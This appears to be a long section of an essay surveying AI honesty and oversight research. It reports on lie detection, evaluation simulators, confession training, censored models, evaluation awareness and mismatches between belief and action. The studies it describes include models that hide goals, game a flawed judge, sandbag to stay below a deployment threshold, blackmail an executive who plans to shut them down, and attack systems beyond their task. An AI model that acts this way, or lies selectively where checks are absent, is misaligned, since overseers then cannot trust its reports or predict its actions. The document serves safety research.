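Some researchers doubt that the neutral answer shows what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a lie detector properly. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example as strategic deception requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, which they argue is difficult at best. They also argue that, for current models, there may be no evidence that would favour one account of those beliefs and goals over its rivals.

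An animal or a model can mislead people without planning to. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, with no idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name.

Another reason is that a model may be playing a part. The model that speaks for the Biden campaign might treat the instructions as a request for fiction and not intend to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. If it does, a model that contradicts its earlier answer may have been honest both times.

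Intent matters even to an observer who only wants to predict actions, because it affects when the model will give false reports. A model that gives them in reaction to the name Alice will stop when the name is absent, whereas one that is trying to deceive Alice would presumably also lie to her under another name. Smith and colleagues recommend experiments in which researchers change one detail of the situation, such as the name, and see whether the behaviour changes.

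A model can misreport a belief only if it has that belief. The strongest evidence that it does comes from cases where its actions show what it knows. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing of any such instructions. When a coded instruction called for an answer arranged as scrolling updates, the model wrote a series of timestamped updates. When asked what another coded instruction said, it replied that it wasn't aware of any. The model could not have followed these instructions without the information it denied having. If beliefs are what an agent's actions and answers reveal, the model's actions here are good evidence that its denial was false.

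There is also evidence that training affects a model differently depending on what it believes. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to say whether its previous answer was true. In one version, they chose questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. Some copies learned to call that answer true, in line with what the model seemed to believe, and became much more honest about unrelated matters. Other copies learned to call it false, in line with the facts, and lacked most of this improvement. It is hard to see why the two kinds of training would have such different effects if the model had no beliefs about these questions.

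Neither experiment shows that a model has a definite belief about everything it might be asked. Smith and colleagues may be right about many everyday cases, and an observer has less reason to trust the model's report in those cases.

### Questions that the trainers cannot check

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the facts. Belief reports would be most useful when researchers don't know them, for example when an AI has found a program flaw that no engineer can see. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training a model to report what it knows in such cases. Latent facts are those the trainers cannot observe.

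*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams, which show how variables affect one another and which of them are an agent's decisions or rewards. In the main example, an AI reads a weather report with figures for temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The trainers see the same report. They can reward a correct answer about the temperature, but they can't base a reward directly on whether the sun was shining, because they have no measurement of it.

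In this setting, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer the agent considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues prove that if what the agent observes is sufficient to identify the right answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct, so honest and truthful answers are the same. This suggests that trainers could reward true answers where they can check them and hope that the agent stays honest where they cannot.

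Suppose an engineer trains an AI to say whether programs are correct. The AI could learn to report its own best guess, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would conclude. Both strategies earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favour honest reports. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts its evaluator's conclusions an evaluation simulator.

| Program | Engineer's conclusion | Honest reporter's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
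|---|---|---|---|
| Works | correct | correct | correct |
| Has an obvious bug | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| Has a bug too subtle for the engineer | correct | flawed | correct |

If the training set contains only programs of the first two kinds, the engineer never makes a mistake, and both agents get full marks. The agents give different answers only on programs of the third kind.

The paper's main theorem generalises this example to training in which the evaluator never makes a mistake but would make some in other settings, and in which the training method doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform equally well. Such training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, so perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty.

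If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, the result depends on whether the agent can learn to predict them. Suppose 10% of the training programs contain a kind of bug that the engineer always misses. An honest agent would agree with the engineer 90% of the time, and an evaluation simulator would agree 100% of the time. Friedl and colleagues prove that when mistakes are learnable, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. If the engineer instead erred on a random 10% of programs, no agent could predict the mistakes, and honest answers would still earn as much reward as any others.

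The word "impossibility" in the paper's title may suggest more than the theorem proves. The theorem doesn't show how likely an evaluation simulator is, and real training methods are more likely to produce some equally successful agents than others. The likelier ones may be those that are easier to learn, or closer to the model that training started from. Friedl and colleagues suggest that trainers might also use evidence from inside the model, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, the proof makes the problem easier by assuming that the agent and its trainers divide the world into the same variables. An agent that uses different variables might have no honest answer to give.

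An evaluation simulator would make belief reports useless when an observer most needs them. Suppose the server agent has detected signs of a corrupted backup that an engineer would overlook. An evaluation simulator reports that the backup is fine, because the engineer would conclude that, so the observer predicts that the agent will delete the customer records. The agent keeps them because it acts on the signs it detected. Past reports would give no warning, since they were all correct. As with the hospital AI, a false report may fit the whole training record.

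### Training a model not to lie

Researchers have tried to get around this problem by training models to be honest on some subjects and testing them on others. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared several such methods in five situations where Claude models gave false answers. They excluded training data about those situations to imitate a developer who cannot check the answers.

| Situation | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
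|---|---|---|
| Pressure from instructions | says false things in a role, on questions from MASK | answers correctly when nobody presses it |
| Harmful request | picks the wrong answer if the user seems to plan harm | picks the right answer when the user seems harmless |
| Password | gets mathematics problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | solves them with the password |
| Secret instruction | denies knowing of an instruction in cipher | follows such instructions |
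| Hidden goal | denies that it aims to exploit flaws in how developers score answers | sometimes reveals the goal when speaking as another character |

The most successful training used conversations in which the model had instructions to deceive. In one, it was an automotive assistant told to play down serious faults in customers' cars. The model learned to admit to these instructions when asked, or to admit that it had just given dangerous advice about a customer's brakes. The conversations did not involve ciphers or passwords, but the average rate of honest answers in the five situations rose from 27% to 52%. It reached 65% when the researchers also used a prompt that described a special mode for completely honest text. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code, helped much less, so the improvement did not come simply from the model forgetting how to lie.

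The gains were uneven. With the best method, the honesty rate was close to 80% or higher for the MASK questions, the harmful requests and the secret instructions. The password model recovered 58% of the performance it showed with the password. The model with a hidden goal improved least, reaching 36% with honesty training and 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well this model knows its own goal, so some of its false answers may not be lies. This weak result is a problem for an observer who has to ask a model about its goals to predict its actions.

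Li and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to confess. They used 770 ordinary factual questions, and the model learned to answer half of them wrongly and then admit it when asked. They tested it on tasks of 20 to 150 steps in which its instructions included a secret objective and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, although that airline's flights cost far more.

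Before training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to one when it had one, and in at most 1% of cases it admitted to one that did not exist. The F1 score, which combines these results and is 1 for perfect detection, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued the secret objectives as successfully as before.

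Some of this improvement may come from disobedience rather than honesty. When its instructions conflicted with what the user asked for, the trained model followed them in 61% of cases, down from 72%, so it may also have ignored the instruction to keep the secret. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation. They tested only objectives that the model could read in its instructions, and they note that it might find a goal acquired in training harder to put into words.

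When the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions, most of the improvement disappeared. The training seems to need examples in which the model itself says something false, and developers cannot easily find them on a subject where they don't know the truth. The best they can do is create lies on a subject they understand, as Li and colleagues did, and hope that the honesty carries over.

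### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that rewards honesty separately from everything else. The model answers a request and then, when prompted, writes a confession that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

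OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to tempt it to misbehave. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved half the time. OpenAI found that nearly all of these failures came from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake, rather than from an attempt to hide it. This is reassuring about the trained model, but it is weak evidence that confession training stops models from lying, because the tests tempted the model to cheat in its answers rather than to lie in its confessions.

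Another experiment used a scoring model that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model being trained learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the scoring model often marked them as correct. Friedl and colleagues would predict this, since the model could learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. The confessions didn't follow the same pattern. Although the same scoring model judged them, they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure, probably because even a poor judge can recognise a miscount once it is pointed out.

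*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might get more reward for confessing honestly. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. The trick gets more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but an honest admission is easy to prove. If the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, admitting the trick gets more reward on average than denying it.

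This argument assumes that the judge can check the admission. Suppose the hospital AI reports that it expects treatment 1 to succeed in 80% of cases under conditions that nobody has tried. The judge has no more reason to accept a true report of the AI's belief than a false one, so both earn the same reward on average. If the AI tells the truth here, it must have learned to do so in cases that someone could check. OpenAI's results support this only indirectly, by showing that confessions remained mostly honest on tests unlike the training tasks.

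Confessions can also leave out the model's motive. Barak and colleagues found that, after an improved version of the training, confessions got better on most tests but apparently worse on one, in which the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, but an observer would need to know the motive to predict what the model will do on the next test. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and still not mention something nobody thought to ask about.

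### Models that companies trained to conceal

When researchers train a model to lie, its lies may be unusually easy to undo. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoids this problem by studying Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political subjects. These models often refuse to answer or give false answers when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

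The researchers chose 90 questions that one such model, Qwen3-32B, often answered falsely, and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. They then tried to get the censored models to state these facts. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller one, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty, none of which concerned censored subjects, it gave 73%. Since the training contained none of these facts, the model must have known them already.

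Some of the best methods may work by making it harder for the model to conceal things, not by making it more honest. Putting 16 other questions with truthful answers before the real question helped a great deal, but so did filling the context with random conversations. Another method dropped the usual chat format and asked the model to continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed every false answer.

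The researchers could also detect lies by asking the censored model to judge its own answers. When they presented the answers as another model's work, the censored model identified false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. Wang and colleagues found the same with their dishonest Claude models. With no special training, these models gave a lie a higher suspicion score than a true answer 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 88% after honesty training with a prompt for honest answers. Methods that looked for signs of lying in the model's internal activations did less well in their tests, although in the Chinese models they sometimes did nearly as well as asking.

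How researchers asked the question made a large difference. When they asked the smaller Qwen model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after true answers than after false ones. An observer who doubts a report may therefore learn more by showing it to a fresh instance of the model as someone else's statement than by asking the model whether it lied. This would not expose a model that tells the same lie whenever the subject comes up, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they made little effort to build such a model.

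In these studies, honesty carried over to subjects that the training had not covered. They provide less evidence about questions the trainers would get wrong, which are the only ones where an honest reporter differs from an evaluation simulator. A model that had learned to say what a well-informed person would conclude about Tiananmen Square would also have passed. The secret instructions in cipher are a better test, because a person who couldn't read the cipher would not know what they meant. The trained model usually told the truth about them. However, the cipher only shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, so a simulator could have learned to answer like an evaluator who can read it. A more decisive experiment would use an evaluator with a known blind spot, keep the affected questions out of training, and test whether the model reports what it knows or what the evaluator would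 say.

### Lies that fall on the important cases

How much a lie damages predictions depends on when the model tells it. Suppose two agents each report 1,000 times on whether a backup exists, and in 50 of these cases an honest answer would lead an engineer to stop the agent from doing something it wants to do. One agent lies in a random 5% of its reports, while the other lies in all 50 of those cases and no others. Both have an honesty rate of about 95%.

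The random liar tells two or three of its lies in the 50 important cases, so an observer who relies on its reports still predicts about 95% of them correctly. With the selective liar, the observer gets all 50 wrong. If a wrong prediction does 1 unit of harm in an ordinary case and 100 in an important one, the random liar's lies do about 300 units of harm in total and the selective liar's do 5,000.

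Repeating the question helps only with the model that lies at random. If its lies are independent, the majority of three answers is false less than 1% of the time. The model that lies selectively has the same reason to lie each time, so it repeats the false answer, and its consistency may make the observer more confident in that answer.

The selective liar is also harder to catch, especially if it tells the truth whenever it expects someone to check, because an audit of its checkable reports would then find no lies. The censored Chinese models are selective in a simpler way, because their developers trained them to conceal particular subjects. A general knowledge test that left out Chinese politics would miss their false answers about it.

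An observer who knew exactly when the selective liar lies could reverse its yes-or-no answers in those cases, which would make its reports as useful as honest ones. Knowing when it lies requires knowing what the agent wants and how it expects people to respond to its answers. An observer without that knowledge can still test the agent where it has a similar reason to lie and the truth can be checked. For instance, the observer could set up a server on which the agent wants to delete a folder and the engineer knows the state of the backup. Random checks would turn up few such cases, since twenty reports drawn from the thousand would include only one on average.

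## When the belief changes between the question and the action

An honest report can still mislead an observer if the belief changes before the model acts. Suppose an observer opens a fresh context, asks the server model how likely it is that a backup of the customer records exists, and gets an honest answer of 95%. The instance that later decides whether to delete the folder has other text in its context, including the output of dozens of commands and its own reasoning about them. Both instances run on the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so they share most of their general knowledge about servers, but they may still disagree about how likely this backup is to exist.

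### Same evidence, different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of one model disagree when they start from the same evidence. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each of three domains. For each case, they asked the model to reason about how likely the event was, without giving a number, and collected five different responses. Starting from each response, they then asked for a probability five separate times. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers for each model in each domain.

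Answers about the same case were closer together when they shared an opening, and the opening typically accounted for about half of the variation.

Suppose that answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, or a variance of 100, with half the variance coming from the openings and half from differences between answers after the same opening. If an observer averages the answers of five fresh instances, the average has a variance of 100/5 = 20. The instance that will act has followed its own opening, which adds a variance of 50, so the observer's typical error about that instance's belief is √(20 + 50) = 8.4 points. Even unlimited fresh answers would only reduce this error to 7.1 points. If the observer instead averages five answers from copies that share the acting instance's opening, the typical error is √(50/5) = 3.2 points, and more answers reduce it further.

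In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested whether the opening also matters for predicting decisions. They collected 20 openings per case and put each of their 16 questions to a new copy of the model that had seen only the case and the opening. They then used their hidden-belief method to predict the decisions from the answers about likelihood, and those answers from the decisions. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the evidence came from the same opening. Evidence from a different opening still helped somewhat, so a report from another instance is worth having when nothing better is available.

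Neither model is among the most capable that Smolin and Wilder tested, and stronger models may be more consistent. But agents at work may be less consistent than these experiments suggest, because their instances also differ in what they have read. Every instance in the experiments read the same description of the case.

The point where an observer interrupts the reasoning may matter too. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) includes a long solution to a geometry problem by the model OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. At many points along the solution, the researchers had the model finish it 16 times and measured how often it reached the right answer. In the first quarter, where the model repeatedly set up a calculation, made mistakes and corrected them, the success rate fluctuated between 62% and 100%. In the later, settled part, it stayed at 100%. This is one example, and it measures success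 rather than belief, but it suggests that an answer given partway through the reasoning may soon be out of date.

### Drift over a long context

The text that agents accumulate as they work can change their views, even if nobody is trying to persuade them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their stance on moral, safety or political questions, gave them something to do, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a stance, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism.

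In one condition, two models debated a moral dilemma or a risky request for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and in a third it researched the same subjects on the web. The table shows how often the models' stances changed in their statements and in their actions.

| Model | After debate: statements / actions | After reading: statements / actions | After research: statements / actions |
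|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |

Statements and actions often changed at different rates. After research, GPT-5 gave a different answer in only 1.7% of cases but acted differently in 9.9%, so an observer who only repeated the question would have noticed little change. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, the listener's statements changed early, while its actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Stable statements are therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour has stopped changing.

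Drift is also hard to predict from whether an agent has read anything relevant. Geng and colleagues found that blanking out the sentences closest in topic to each question had no consistent effect on how often models changed their stance. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its stance in 90% of cases even with 200 such sentences blanked out.

A model that comes to favour gun control may have changed what it wants rather than what it believes is true, so the study is only indirect evidence about beliefs such as whether a backup exists. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since a model may answer differently the second time even if nothing happens in between. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

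### New evidence and pushback

Some changes of belief are desirable. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark mainly about how well models track their users' beliefs, distinguishes revision, which new evidence causes, from drift, which happens without new evidence. An observer is more likely to predict revision than drift.

Suppose the server agent starts out 95% confident in the backup and then finds an error message in a log. It thinks that this message appears on 5% of servers with a working backup and on 90% of servers without one. By the rules of probability, its confidence should fall to

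(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 51%

If the agent deletes folders only when it is more than 90% confident, it will now keep this one, although the observer would have predicted deletion from its earlier report. The observer could have asked in advance how confident the agent would be after such a message. But this only works if the observer anticipates the message and the agent revises its belief as it said it would.

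*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' beliefs stay consistent as their context grows. It used multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so that a model's skill at the task would not affect the result. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent but also led to more logical failures. Size alone did not improve consistency.

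A model may also change its answer without receiving any evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes experiments in which assistants abandoned correct answers after a user disagreed, and others in which accuracy dropped after a user merely asked for reassurance. These results don't establish whether the models took the challenge as evidence and changed their beliefs, or kept their beliefs and changed only what they were willing to say.

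If an engineer asks the server agent "are you sure?" and it backs down, its belief may have changed or it may only be agreeing with the engineer. It will leave the folder alone if its belief changed, but may delete it once the engineer has gone if it was only being agreeable. An observer can investigate by running copies of the agent with and without the engineer's question and comparing what they do rather than what they say.

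### The persona a model has adopted

Smolin and Wilder mention that a belief might belong to a persona the model is told to adopt, rather than to the model as a whole or to a single instance. For example, if a company instructs some instances to act as cautious auditors and others as engineers in a hurry, all the auditors might share a belief about the backup that the engineers lack. Smolin and Wilder did not test this, but their branching method would suit such a test. An observer could give the same logs to many instances of each persona and calculate how much of the variation in their answers comes from the persona.

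A persona can change what a model reports. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a Claude model to have a hidden goal, which it sometimes revealed when speaking as another character. The change of character probably affected what the model was willing to say, not what it believed. The model's decisions can help to show whether a persona has changed its belief or only its report. If the model reports less confidence as the auditor than as the engineer but deletes the same folders under the same stakes, the persona has probably changed only the report. If it also deletes less as the auditor, it may have a different belief, or it may care more about losing data. The safest course is to question the model under the same instructions it will have when it acts.

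### The belief that this is a test

An agent can be as confident in a test as in real use that the records are backed up, and still act differently because it thinks the test server is fake and deleting its records would do no harm. Developers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. This belief makes behaviour especially hard to predict, because a model is most likely to form it under the conditions in which observers study it.

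Models recognise tests far more often than they mistake real use for a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that researchers examining a Claude model's internals found signs that it thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. Six models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

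Newer models tend to notice more often that they are being tested. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. In Apollo Research's tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra shows still more signs of awareness, according to a passage from its system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

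Models often don't mention their suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, breaks the model's turns down as follows:

| Sign that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written statement only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model showed clear signs of suspicion in 7.6% of turns but wrote about it in only 1.1%, so someone who read only its text would have missed about six in seven of these cases.

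*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model which classifies a transcript as a test when asked later may not have recognised the test while it was answering. The later instance sees a question that the earlier one did not, and the question itself can be a clue. In a 2025 study of nine models, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, some models concluded that they were being tested just from seeing such a question. The models distinguished tests from real use much better than chance, but they guessed "test" too often.

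### What a suspected test does to behaviour

The cleanest way to measure the effect of this belief is to change it and leave everything else alone. Anthropic came close to this with a scenario in which Claude works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the original test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that the model sometimes did after researchers switched off internal patterns they associated with ideas such as "fake" and "fictional". The emails were the same. The intervention may have disturbed more than one belief, but anyone who predicted real behaviour from the original test would have been too optimistic.

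OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its study of warnings. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. What a model thought the test was measuring made a large difference. Models that correctly guessed that it was about warnings respected them in 61.3% of cases. Models that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the task respected them in only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

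A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose an agent respects warnings 40% of the time if it suspects a test and 80% of the time otherwise, and that it suspects a test in 70% of test cases and 10% of real ones. It will respect warnings in

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%

of test cases, and in 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76% of real ones. If the first two rates were the other way round, the test would make the agent look better than it is.

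The effect varies widely between models. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow, such as one that required setting sympathy aside, and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. How often the models followed the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, according to Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work in which adding or removing remarks about a test in models' written reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. That result concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and it may reflect the effect of the remarks more than that of the belief, since a model can suspect a test without writing so.

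A model that mistakes real use for a test can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked systems outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, these runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly said that parts of their environment were simulated, and then overstepped their instructions.

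### Asking late without disturbing the agent

This suggests asking as late as possible, in the context where the agent will act, and more than once. In the server example, the software that runs the agent could pause it just before a deletion and make five copies of it, each with everything in its context, including its reasoning. The software could then ask each copy how likely it is that a backup exists, discard the copies, and let the original continue. The original never sees the question, so asking doesn't change its behaviour.

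Repeating the question also shows how confident the observer can be in the prediction. If the agent deletes a folder when its confidence is above 90%, and five copies answer between 96% and 99%, the observer can expect a deletion. If they answer between 84% and 95%, the original might or might not delete the folder, so their average doesn't support a confident prediction.

A copy is an imperfect substitute for the original because it has seen a question that the original has not, and that question may make it suspect a test. This matters most when the observer asks whether the copy thinks it is in a test, and probably less when they ask about the backup. Someone outside the company that runs the model may also be unable to copy its reasoning.

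Late questions can stop a deletion, but they can't help a company decide whether to release the agent. To inform that decision, OpenAI replays the openings of real conversations and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this gave rates of evaluation awareness much closer to those in real use than ordinary tests did. An observer could ask belief questions at the same points. The answers would predict how often the agent will do something across many conversations, but not what it will do in any one of them.

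Replays are still somewhat recognisable. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra continue more than 54,000 of its staff's programming tasks while another model imitated the tools' responses. A model acting as judge mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models.

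Sometimes the observer can only question the acting instance itself. The question and answer then become part of its context. Answering commits the agent to the figure it gave, and the question may prompt it to check the backup again. A second check helps protect the records, but the report then no longer predicts what the agent would have done without the question. If the company plans to ask before every deletion, it should include the question in its tests too, so that they measure the agent as it will run.

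An observer can measure how much the question changes the agent's behaviour by running the agent on the same tasks with and without it. Small effects take many runs to detect. If the agent deletes the folder about half the time, 200 independent runs with the question and 200 without give a difference with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the observer could miss an effect that changes the agent's decision in one run in twenty.

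## When models act against what they report

A model can report its belief honestly, keep that belief until it acts, and still choose an action that makes little sense given the belief. The server agent might be 95% sure that the folder is backed up, want the space, and still leave the folder alone. Researchers have found many mismatches between what models say they believe and what they do. Some are probably real failures to act on a belief, while others may come from how researchers measured the belief or the action.

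### Betting against a stated belief

If a betting market puts the chance of an event at 45% and a trader thinks it is 55%, the trader should bet that the event will happen. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models bet in line with their beliefs. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

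The researchers first asked for the model's belief without showing it the market's. In one version the model stated a probability. In another it answered "T" or "F", and the researchers used the probability that it gave to answering "T". They then showed the model the market probability and asked it to bet some of its $100. They gave it one of two goals. To maximise its expected money, it should stake everything on the side where the market offers better odds than its belief warrants. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake less. If the market probability is m and the model believes a higher probability p, the best share to stake is

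(p − m) / (1 − m)

so a model that believes 55.4% when the market has 45.4% should bet $18.30 on the event.

Models bet on the side their stated belief favoured at most 79% of the time, whatever the combination of model, goal and way of asking. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bets, on average, than if they had bet nothing.

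The models could mostly do the task when the probability was obvious. Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at market odds of 25% or 75% for heads, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. Each model's bets on the Metaculus questions were also consistent across the two goals, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 between the sides it chose, so its earlier bets would have predicted its next one better than its stated belief would.

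However, the models may have bet on different beliefs from those they had reported. Each model was instructed to form its own estimate before betting, and by then it had seen the market probability. Pal and colleagues compared the bet with the estimate the model had reported earlier. A model that moved its estimate part of the way towards the market would still bet on the same side, but estimates also vary by chance. Suppose a model's estimates centre on 55% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the market probability is 50%, the new estimate will fall below it about 31% of the time, and the model will bet the other way.

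The GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Random bets would do so in about half of cases, so chance cannot explain the result, and some systematic tendency must have pushed the bets away from the reports. For example, a model might report cautious probabilities but tend to bet on favourites. If it reports 80% for an event when the market implies 90%, it should bet against the event, but this tendency would lead it to bet on the event instead.

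### Playing a character

Economists use the trust game to study how far people trust strangers. The first player has $10 and sends any part of it to the second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how the first player's traits would affect the amount sent. For instance, a model might rank age groups from most to least generous. Each model then played the first player as each of 50 invented people, and the researchers checked whether the amounts it sent followed its own ranking.

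The researchers measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. They asked for the rankings in three ways, with or without the rules of the game, and in terms of trust or dollars. Depending on the wording, the median correlation across nine traits ranged from 0.40 to 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, from 0.49 to 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Explaining the game before asking did not help. With all three wordings, every model correctly predicted the order for openness to experience, but the correlation for education was negative.

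When the models predicted dollar amounts, they also overestimated how much traits would matter. Openness explained far less of the variation in how much money the characters sent than the models had predicted.

Next, the researchers put either a model's own stated beliefs or altered versions of them into its instructions before it played. The table shows how closely the amounts followed the beliefs. The first column gives the match when the instructions contained no beliefs.

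| Model | No beliefs shown | Own beliefs | Slightly altered beliefs | Heavily altered beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.40 | about 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.40 |

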